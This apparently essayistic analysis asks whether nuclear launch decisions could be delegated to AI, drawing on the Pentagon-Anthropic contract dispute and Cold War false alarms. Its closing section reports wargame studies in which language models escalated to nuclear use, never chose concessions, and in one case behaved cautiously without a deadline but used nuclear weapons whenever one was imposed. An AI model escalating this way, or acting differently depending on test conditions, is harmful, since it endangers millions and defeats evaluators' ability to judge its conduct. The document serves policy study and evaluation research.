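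Moral rules, like laws, can have exceptions. A valid waiver or a new statute would be enough for a legal exception, but a government that wanted a moral exception would have to explain why the reasons against delegating launch decisions to AI do not apply in its emergency.

An ethical exclusion is also much narrower than an objection to nuclear weapons. It requires a human to decide before any launch, but that decision could still be terrible. People who think nuclear deterrence is justified can accept the exclusion, and so can people who think any use of the weapons would be wrong.

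### Why delegation would be wrong, and for how long

Some people oppose delegation on outcome-based grounds, because they expect bad results such as a launch after a false alarm. Others have an act-based objection. They think delegating is wrong in itself, because a decision to kill on this scale needs a person who can weigh it morally and answer for it. People who cared only about outcomes would have to accept a machine known to make fewer mistaken launches than any human leader, but people with an act-based objection would still refuse it.

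The rule can also be either absolute, forbidding delegation permanently, or conditional, holding only until machines improve. Outcome-based rules are often conditional, but one could argue for an absolute one because nobody can test a launch system in real nuclear wars, so there will never be enough evidence to trust it. An act-based rule can be conditional too. If delegation is wrong because machines lack moral judgment, the objection would not apply to a machine that had it.

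General Karakaev took the plainest conditional position when he called replacing a human in Russia's launch decision "currently impractical". At the opposite extreme are the Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), fourteen scholars who filed a brief in an American court case. They argue that a just use of force requires a human to judge whether the force is proportionate and whether it spares civilians. They say these judgments take practical wisdom and are "not mere pattern matching", so a weapon that selects and attacks targets without meaningful human oversight could never meet the requirement, however accurate it became. Their brief is about autonomous weapons in general, but the argument would also apply to an automatic nuclear launch.

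The argument assumes that a person must judge each particular use of force. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), allows commanders to decide more in advance. If a commander authorizes an autonomous system to attack certain kinds of target within set limits, Filler thinks the commander has delegated only the execution and remains responsible. Filler also warns that refusing to use AI can be wrong when using it would have spared civilians. Yet Filler insists in the same chapter that the authority to kill must remain human, partly because being killed by an algorithm is an affront to human dignity.

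Filler hardly mentions nuclear weapons, and it is unclear how these views would apply to them. A president who switched on automatic retaliation days before an attack could claim to have delegated only the execution of the launch, but the machine would also be making the decision to launch.

Most published positions mix the two grounds. Rob Maness, a retired Air Force colonel who commanded a bomber squadron and a nuclear wing, wrote in Stars and Stripes in 2025 that AI might invent information, inherit biases from its training data or be hacked. Better engineering could reduce all of these risks. But Maness also called it "abhorrent" to delegate life-and-death decisions to algorithms, and said the president must bear the moral weight of using nuclear weapons. This objection is act-based, so better engineering would not resolve it. Maness wants AI kept out of the president's decision-making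 process altogether, which goes further than a ban on delegation.

Shanahan states as an absolute rule that the launch decision "must remain a distinctly human responsibility". He expects AI to match or exceed human performance in more and more national security work, so he can't be relying only on machines being worse at the job. Part of his case is precaution, since nobody can fully model a nuclear command system in a real crisis. He also asserts, without arguing for it, that machines cannot replicate certain human abilities, including moral judgment. His list of these abilities includes deductive reasoning, which AI systems already do well. He doesn't say whether a machine without moral judgment would choose badly, or whether letting it choose would be wrong even if it chose well.

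The article *AI In The Line Of Fire* accepts AI advice on nuclear use but argues that humans should remain the final decision-makers. It says AI "currently cannot, and must not" replace judgments based on values. "Must not" sounds permanent, even if "currently cannot" stops being true. A government that left the final decision to humans only because of AI's present limits could abandon that rule after a run of good test results.

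### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, fought over whether a supplier could set limits stricter than the law. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited the Pentagon from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

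On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) strongly supported using AI to defend democracies but said that the company could not "in good conscience" grant the access the Pentagon wanted.

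Anthropic had different reasons for its two limits. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. This objection depends on outcomes and on Claude's current reliability, and the Catholic scholars noted that their own was stricter. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance partly because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A more capable model would not solve that problem and might make it worse.

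According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, but it still insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". The dispute was therefore less about any planned use of Claude than about whether a supplier could forbid something the law allowed. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" when they met, but later publicly accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations.

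On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label. The company sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On August 27 the district court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and set aside one designation. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report on a small website that covers AI disputes, quotes the majority as saying that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects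 it to agree. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic's limits were morally right.

#### Whether nuclear weapons came up

Nuclear attack came up in the negotiations as a question about missile defence. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports that in early December 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's version involves an intercontinental ballistic missile and dates the meeting to January, but Michael's court declaration supports December.

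People on the government's side said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should contact Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said that every version of its proposed contract had allowed missile defence. Michael later declared that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call "in real time" for an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence in the record that the company had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy, but that finding does not settle what Amodei said in the meeting.

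In *AI Goes to War*, Klare (2026) writes that Michael asked whether Anthropic would oppose Claude's use in "nuclear operations", and that Amodei reportedly said no. That question is broader than the one in the other accounts, which concern only shooting missiles down. The two men did not discuss letting AI launch nuclear weapons in any of them. A senior defence official told the Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that a human would remain in the loop for every decision on nuclear use, and that the department was not considering any policy to give that decision to AI.

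The contract terms could still affect a nuclear launch because the law does not clearly ban delegating the decision to AI. A supplier that agreed to "all lawful uses" would be relying mainly on the Pentagon's own policy to prevent that delegation. Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare would probably have ruled out an automatic launch while allowing Claude to support a human decision.

### Objections to a moral limit beyond the law

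The dispute supplies some evidence for the sceptical view that ethics without law restrains nobody. Anthropic's limits existed only in contracts, and the company could not enforce them technically or see how the military used Claude. According to officials cited in the report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, other leading AI companies had accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's company xAI had also signed a deal for classified systems. Anthropic's refusal limited its own agreements but did not deprive the Pentagon of AI.

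A law would not necessarily do better than an ethical exclusion once a launch was under way, since no court could stop a president within a few minutes. Moral reasons can have an effect earlier, when legislators decide whether to pay for an automatic system and engineers decide whether to build it. The Pentagon's nuclear policy also shows that governments sometimes restrain themselves without a clear legal duty, though this is only weak evidence of moral restraint, because presidents may just want to keep the power. People who accept an ethical exclusion therefore have good reason to want a legal ban as well, but the lack of one doesn't make it right to let AI make the decision.

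Another objection is that the law already contains the relevant ethics, since the rules of war reflect moral ideas about protecting civilians. A separate exclusion might let people replace rules that states have agreed on with their own opinions. The objection has some truth, because the Catholic scholars' argument about proportionality closely resembles a legal rule, and Amoroso and colleagues think existing law already requires meaningful human control.

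But Filler argues that obeying the rules is different from exercising judgment. In one example, software learns in cities to flag certain behaviour as hostile, and a military then uses it in the countryside, where the same behaviour is ordinary. The software works as certified, yet a commander who relies on the certificate may attack civilians. *AI In The Line Of Fire* raises a similar problem about nuclear war. If AI estimates a 70 percent chance of a second enemy strike, should leaders act on that and ignore the 30 percent chance that the enemy will back down? The law limits what leaders may do but does not determine their choice. It may also be out of date, as Anthropic thought surveillance law was, or authorize something wrong. People need moral standards outside the law to judge whether a legislature should change it.

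The Trump administration and its supporters objected mainly to a private company setting limits on an elected government. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Michael accused Amodei of wanting to control the military personally. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said that military authority belonged to the commander in chief and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues on more practical grounds that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical system creates uncertainty for the people who depend on it.

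This argument is strong against letting a company approve operations during an attack, but much weaker against a company that openly refuses certain work beforehand. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, and the district court said the department was free to choose one. But with AI, these two kinds of influence can be hard to separate. The district court found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model already in use, but the appeals court answered that the military also needs new versions, and that Anthropic's training shapes how each one behaves.

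A similar distinction applies to officers. An officer who resigns rather than help install an automatic launch system leaves the government free to find someone else, while one who secretly disables the system overrules the government. Someone can believe that delegating launch decisions is wrong without believing that every engineer or officer may use any means to stop it.

An elected government can also adopt the exclusion itself. Albergotti cites an argument from Lawfare, a legal publication, that Congress should set the rules for military AI instead of leaving them to "bilateral haggling" between a defence secretary and a chief executive. Legislators would still need to hear from people who know the systems and object to some of their uses. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her appeals court dissent that, under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's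 demands or risk the same label. A company in that position may keep its objections to itself.

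## The argument from irreversible error

The main outcome-based reason for keeping AI out of the launch decision is that a machine might fire nuclear weapons by mistake. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every system for making decisions sometimes errs, whether it consists of people, machines or both.
2. Nobody can undo a mistaken nuclear launch, and it may kill millions of people.
3. No test can show that a machine's rate of mistaken launches is low enough, because there are no real nuclear wars to test it on.
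4. A human choice adds an independent check, which can stop some of the launches a machine would get wrong.
5. Governments should therefore not delegate the launch decision to a machine.

Few people dispute the first two premises. The lack of real tests applies to people as well as AI, which makes it less decisive. No leader has ever had to answer a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed country, so nobody knows how often leaders would decide wrongly. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that a human choice adds an independent check. Much of the evidence for that claim comes from four false alarms between 1979 and 1995.

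### Four false alarms

American officers often dealt with doubtful warnings. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 78 occasions in 1979 when duty officers conferred about a detection that might have threatened North America. If the commander of NORAD thought a threat was possible, more senior officers joined a "threat assessment conference". This happened four times in 1979 and 1980. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

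*Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) describes one of these conferences that ended after just seven minutes, when NORAD found a computer mistake. Odom was the military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. At four in the morning on October 3, 1979, he took a call reporting that a submarine off Oregon had launched a missile. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes" before it struck. Radar had in fact picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

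#### The test scenario, November 1979

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack because a simulation meant for testing had got into the live warning display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). The display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. Brown wrote that officers at other command posts, which received some of the satellite and radar data directly, noticed the mismatch within sixty seconds, and that a conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes. Meanwhile, at least ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

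Accounts of the incident conflict. Brown said that no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, writes that launch centres for land-based missiles received a preliminary warning. A later posting by the National Security Archive reports that eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens, NORAD concluded that an attack "was underway". That is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes, and Brown had an interest in reassuring the president. But the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD officers told Senator Hart they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start.

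Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, writes in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report a Soviet attack. In a second call, Odom said there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 9, but Forden says that day's alarm began shortly before nine in the morning. The calls may have come during the next major alarm, which began at 2:26 a.m.

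#### The failed chip, June 1980

That alarm came on June 3, 1980. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, saw two submarine-launched missiles on its display. Eighteen seconds later, the display showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, and ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared and then showed land-based missiles. Soon the Pentagon's screens showed an attack as well. According to a fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980), the president's airborne command post taxied into position for takeoff, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.

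Within minutes all the command posts concluded that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some zeros with 2s. The false warnings returned on June 6 while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, but Brown later told Carter that the suspected chip had not failed again in tests.

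Hart and Goldwater said that trained people had judged the data at every step, so the United States had not come close to war. They also wondered whether those people would have recognized a real attack if erroneous data had arrived just before it.

#### Petrov and the satellites, September 1983

The Soviet alarm of September 26, 1983 was harder to dismiss because it came from the sensors themselves. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from a new satellite system. Shortly after midnight, the system reported one missile launch from the United States, and eventually five. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that the sun, a satellite and an American missile field had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. The satellites were supposed to give about thirty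 minutes' warning, while Soviet radars gave at most about fifteen because they could not detect warheads below the horizon.

A case study by Chatham House, a British research institute, describes Petrov's reasoning. Other satellite readings matched the first warning, and bad weather prevented a visual check. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which made Petrov suspicious because that rating should not have been possible in such conditions. He also expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, and had spent weeks debugging the main computer. He reported a false alarm, though he later put the odds that he was right at 50-50. Chatham House estimates that there were eight to fifteen minutes for checks.

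*What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) repeats the popular view that Petrov saved the world from nuclear escalation. That is true only if Soviet leaders were ready to launch on a satellite warning. Chatham House reports that the Soviet Union is believed to have had a policy of launching only under attack, and that the alarm could have led to a preliminary command preparing forces to receive a launch order. It is also unclear whether Petrov could have stopped the warning. Forden and colleagues think the satellite reports may have gone to the General Staff automatically, in which case senior officers would also have had to judge them. Petrov made a good decision under great pressure, but the evidence does not show that a different decision would have started a war.

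#### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On January 25, 1995, Russian radar operators detected a large rocket rising from the Norwegian island of Andøya. It carried instruments for studying the northern lights. The equipment worked correctly, but the rocket resembled an American Trident missile on radar, and people misread it. The Russians considered whether it was meant to explode high in the atmosphere and blind their radars before a larger attack. In December, Norway had sent its neighbours a notice of the launch, but the radar operators did not have it.

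Forden argues that Russia's satellites must have shown no massive attack coming from the American missile fields. The Russians also worked out that the rocket was heading away from them. It fell into the sea 24 minutes after launch, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile*.

President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. According to Chatham House, however, it is unclear when Yeltsin became involved, and in one version of events officials staged the activation a day late to display Russia's readiness. Former CIA director James Woolsey testified that there was "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert", according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Russia Matters collects opinions ranging from a claim that global nuclear war almost started to the view of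 Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, that people have seriously exaggerated the danger.

### Where the independent check came from

People kept these alarms from escalating, but a simple program might have done the same in at least three cases. In 1979 and 1980 the sensors had detected nothing, so a rule that required both satellites and radars to report an attack would have blocked a launch. It would also have blocked one in 1983, when no radar confirmed the satellite warning. In each case a second source was available or would soon have been, and a machine can use more than one source.

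But people also noticed things that nobody had written into the rules. Petrov distrusted a warning because its stated confidence level was too high and the reported attack too small. In June 1980, SAC's instructions were to alert the bombers on any sign of a missile attack. SAC told its duty officers only afterwards that, under most conditions, they should first compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors. A program written before June 1980 might have had the same gap.

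Critics can object that a person who sees only the machine's data adds no independent check. This would have been largely true of Perimeter's duty officers, if Hoffman's account is right. Petrov's position was only somewhat better. If sunlight had produced hundreds of apparent launches instead of five, he would have lost his best reason for doubt, and Forden thinks the Soviet Union might then have launched by mistake.

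A human check is therefore useful only if the person has separate data or relevant knowledge that the machine lacks, and has time to use it. AI might provide some of that time by detecting attacks sooner, but Amoroso and colleagues point out that officers would have to verify the AI's warning, which could use up the time saved. Officers who trusted the machine too readily might not check it at all.

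### How often a warning would be real

Even a very accurate warning system can be wrong most of the times it reports an attack, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a state has a 1 in 10,000 chance of suffering a nuclear attack in any year, and that its warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and produces one false warning per 1,000 years on average. About 91 percent of the system's warnings would then be false.

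Over a million years the state would suffer about 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also produce about 1,000 false warnings. Only 99 of the 1,099 warnings, or about 9 percent, would be real.

Suppose the state connects the system to its weapons, so that every warning causes a launch. The chance of a year without a false warning is about 0.999, so the chance of at least one false launch in fifty years is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 percent. If nine states did this and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one false launch in that time would be 1 − 0.999⁴⁵⁰, or about 36 percent.

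| Change to the invented figures | Share of warnings that are real | Chance of a false launch in 50 years, one state | Chance of a false launch in 50 years, nine states |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 9% | 5% | 36% |
| Yearly chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 5% | 36% |
| System detects every attack | 9% | 5% | 36% |
| One false warning per 100 years | 1% | 39% | 99% |
| One false warning per 10,000 years | 50% | 0.5% | 4% |

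Better detection makes almost no difference. An attack is more likely in a crisis, so a president would be right to take a warning more seriously then. But this does not make a false launch less likely, because that risk depends on the rate of false warnings, which might also rise in a crisis, when armed forces move and train in unusual ways.

Nobody knows how often automated systems would launch by mistake. NORAD's computers produced two major false warnings within seven months, far more than one in a thousand years, but a machine that required confirmation from both satellites and radars would have ignored both warnings. A machine that required evidence of nuclear explosions, as Perimeter did, might have an even lower error rate. Treating errors as independent also understates the danger, because one state's false launch would give its target a real warning, and if the target had an automated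 system too, that system would fire back.

#### When failing to retaliate is the mistake

The table counts mistaken launches but leaves out failures to retaliate after a real attack, which a human check would make more likely. Suppose a person rejects 90 percent of false warnings but also wrongly rejects 10 percent of real ones. On the original figures, this person would prevent 900 mistaken launches and about 10 justified retaliations over a million years. The check would be worth having unless failing to retaliate were about ninety times as bad as launching by mistake.

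A mistaken launch seems worse than a mistaken decision to wait. A mistaken launch kills people who were in no danger and may start a nuclear war. Retaliation cannot save anyone killed by the enemy's first strike, although it might save others by destroying weapons the enemy has not yet fired. A wrong decision to wait is also easier to correct, because a leader whose submarines survive can still order them to fire the next day.

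The balance changes if attacks are more common and the machine gives fewer false warnings. With a yearly attack chance of 1 in 100 and one false warning per 10,000 years, the same person would prevent 90 mistaken launches and 990 retaliations. The calculation also assumes the human check does not affect how often enemies attack. Supporters of automatic retaliation reject this assumption because they think an enemy who expects hesitation is more likely to strike.

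### Testing without a nuclear war

The most direct way to measure a machine's error rate is to run it and wait. To be 95 percent confident that a system produces less than one false warning per 1,000 years, engineers would have to run it for about 3,000 years without seeing one. Nine identical systems in parallel would still need more than three centuries. Simulations are much faster, but they include only the situations their designers thought of. Even a foreseen problem can cause a false warning. Soviet designers chose a viewing angle for their early-warning satellites that was supposed to reduce reflected sunlight, but in 1983 the system mistook reflected sunlight for missile launches.

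Some parts of a launch system are easier to test. Satellites regularly observe real missiles, and Forden notes that American satellites detected every Scud Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. Engineers could also run an AI alongside the existing warning system for years without connecting the AI to any weapon.

AI may well reduce false warnings. Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to help the Space Force discard false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other software could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or recognize when a sensor was failing. These tools all support decisions rather than make them, so a government could benefit from them without delegating the launch decision.

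Good results in peacetime would not show how a machine would behave in a nuclear crisis. Messmer points out that few such crises have occurred, so there is little training data, and that each depends on the history and strategic culture of the countries involved. A system trained on other crises might therefore misinterpret what it detected. Amoroso and colleagues add that high accuracy in tests can't rule out a rare false detection, and that machine-learning systems sometimes make errors no person would make.

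A machine might also detect a launch correctly but misjudge what it meant. Agahi argues that this judgment requires political and military context that AI may lack. In 1995 the radar operators had detected a real rocket, but they needed the information in a Norwegian letter to interpret it correctly.

Human leaders are no easier to test than machines. But a government that keeps both a machine's warning and a human decision needs only that the two not fail at the same time. This is a weaker requirement than proving that one of them is reliable enough alone, although nobody can precisely measure the chance of both failing together either.

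### Accidents in tightly linked systems

Accident theory gives a reason to expect faults that no test has revealed. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in technologies that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex technology, small failures can combine in ways that neither designers nor operators expect. In a tightly coupled one, each step follows the last so quickly that people have little chance to stop a failure from spreading. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

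The 1980 alarm fits the theory well. NORAD sent test messages to make sure a real warning would get through, but their format meant that a broken chip could turn them into attack warnings. NORAD had no display of what it was sending to other command posts, so its officers could not see the error. Their search for the fault then caused another alarm.

Officials had responded to the 1979 alarm by fixing that particular problem. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but did not get the money. After the alarm, Brown told Carter that new restrictions on connecting the test computer had made a similar incident impossible. The next failure came from a different part of the system. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, Sagan thought that officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes because they were reluctant to admit failings in their organizations.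 He also argued that the alarms might have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension.

Delegating the launch decision would make the system more tightly coupled. In June 1980 false data led bomber crews to start their engines, but people still had to make several more decisions before an attack could begin. Delegation would take the last of those decisions away from people. It would also link rival countries more closely. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and set off a chain reaction. An American defence official could only hope that the Soviets had similar safeguards. If both countries automated their launch decisions, neither could count on a person to interrupt a chain reaction.

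Perrow's theory does not give a rate for accidents, so an "inevitable" accident could happen once in ten years or once in ten thousand. No false alarm has yet caused a nuclear launch. Other scholars of organizations argue that good training, backup systems and a strong safety culture can keep dangerous technologies very safe. Brown took a similar view of the 1979 alarm, writing that the system had corrected its errors before they could spread, but gave much of the credit to a design that let human judgment override computer mistakes. Even on this optimistic interpretation, the record supports a system that includes a human decision.

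### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a rule for acting when nobody knows the probability of a disaster. It became prominent in environmental policy. Its moderate form holds that if something threatens serious or irreversible harm, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for failing to prevent it. Stronger versions require anyone who wants to introduce a risky technology to show first that it is safe. Shanahan thinks there may be no better case for the principle than AI in nuclear operations. If supporters of delegation had to prove that a machine's error rate was low enough, they would probably fail, because the error rate is difficult to test.

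The strong version seems to condemn nuclear weapons themselves, since they threaten irreversible harm under human control too and nobody can prove that the risk is acceptably low. Many supporters of the ban treaty would welcome that conclusion. But someone who thinks that nuclear deterrence prevents major wars could use the same principle against disarmament, which might also lead to catastrophe. If every choice carries a risk of irreversible disaster, a principle that forbids all such risks gives no guidance.

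A more limited version of the argument takes the weapons as given and compares two ways of controlling them. Delegating launch decisions to AI removes a check that might stop an irreversible mistake, so a government should not do it without good evidence of a benefit that outweighs the extra risk. People who disagree about disarmament can agree on this, just as someone who wants a chemical plant closed can insist that it keep its safety valves in the meantime. This version is easier to defend, but it excludes AI only conditionally. It would not rule out automatic retaliation if that prevented many more nuclear attacks than it caused by accident.

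The same reasoning counts against some human decisions. A president who launches on warning has only minutes to add anything to the sensor data. Bruce Blair argued that when American planners adopted an option to launch under attack in the late 1970s, they weakened the earlier safeguard of confirming that a nuclear attack was really happening. Anyone who opposes delegating launch decisions to AI because errors are irreversible therefore also has a reason to want presidents to wait for better evidence, even if the country might lose its land-based missiles in the meantime.

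## Whether an AI could decide better than a human leader

A human check is only worth keeping if the human is reasonably good at checking. Leaders may be exhausted, frightened, ill or badly briefed when a warning arrives, and an AI would not lose sleep or panic. This leads to the strongest objection to an outcome-based exclusion:

1. A government should choose the way of making launch decisions that leads to the fewest wrongful nuclear attacks, meaning attacks that answer a false alarm or have no adequate moral justification.
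2. An AI may one day start fewer wrongful attacks than any human leader would.
3. If that happens, the government should let the AI decide, and keeping it out would be wrong.

In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, host Jordan Schneider compares military AI to Waymo's self-driving taxis. He would choose a Waymo over an average human driver "10 times out of 10", even though it might make mistakes a person would not. He was talking mainly about intelligence and targeting, but the same reasoning could apply to the launch decision. The argument rests on a prediction about future AI, so the faults of present models don't refute it.

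### The case against a lone decider

Critics of sole authority have long argued that one person should not be able to start a nuclear war. The code on the "biscuit" identifies the caller but doesn't show whether the caller is sober, sane or well informed. In August 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency collapsed, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out a nuclear order from the president. Schlesinger had no clear legal authority to add that step. In March 1981, Ronald Reagan had emergency surgery after a gunman shot him, and no one formally transferred his powers to the vice president.

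In 1973, Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training to join a missile crew, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force told him he did not need to know, removed him from training and later discharged him.

The Air Force had practical reasons to discourage the question. A crew has no time to assess a president's mental state, and an enemy might doubt American threats if every crew could make its own assessment. But nobody higher in the chain of command is responsible for confirming that the president is fit to decide. The vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare a president unable to serve, which makes the vice president acting president, but this would probably take longer than a missile's flight.

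Even a healthy leader may reason badly about killing on this scale. Psychologists use the term "psychic numbing" for people's failure to feel more concern as the number of victims grows, so that a million deaths may not seem much worse than a hundred thousand. Slovic and Lin warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that current AI could amplify leaders' cognitive blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm them with information. If they are right, a badly designed AI adviser could make human leaders look worse at making these decisions than they would be without it.

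Most critics of sole authority want to involve more people in the decision. Some members of Congress have proposed requiring a declaration of war before a president can use nuclear weapons first. Others would require a second official to consent. These reforms suit first use best, because it has no deadline. They would be harder to apply once missiles were in the air, when the second official might be dead or out of reach.

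No human leader has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, which is a better record than this list of weaknesses suggests. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that leaders in very different political systems have had strong incentives to avoid using the weapons. But Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, points out that the record covers only about 80 years and the taboo on nuclear use might break under pressure that no leader has yet faced.

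### How AI models behave in simulated crises

Researchers have tested large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in fictional nuclear crises. They did not intend the tests to show that the models are fit to make launch decisions. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting the models make nuclear decisions, and the AI company Scale AI opposes it outright in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026).

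Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known early experiment in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They had five models, now obsolete, play nations in a wargame. All five escalated to some degree, in patterns that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

#### Payne's tournament

In Payne's longer and more elaborate game, three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The thirty possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes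 replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and informed only the affected side.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. Both sides made nuclear threats or sent other nuclear signals in 95 percent of them, which is closer to the figure in King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the accident rule escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2.

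In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and never won. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 percent of games. In one game it was mostly restrained for eighteen turns, then ordered a large nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned this into all-out war. Testing GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have made it seem much more cautious than it was. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change.

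#### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, by Jensen and colleagues, covers more situations in less depth. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country making the decision and some of the wording, and gave each version to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

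The models chose a nuclear option in 8 to 23 percent of escalation answers, depending on the model. Almost all of these were threats. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

These rates can't be compared directly with Payne's much higher ones, because Payne counted whole games, and each game offers many chances to use a weapon. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47 percent. Even a small chance that an AI will recommend nuclear use at each decision could therefore be dangerous in a long crisis.

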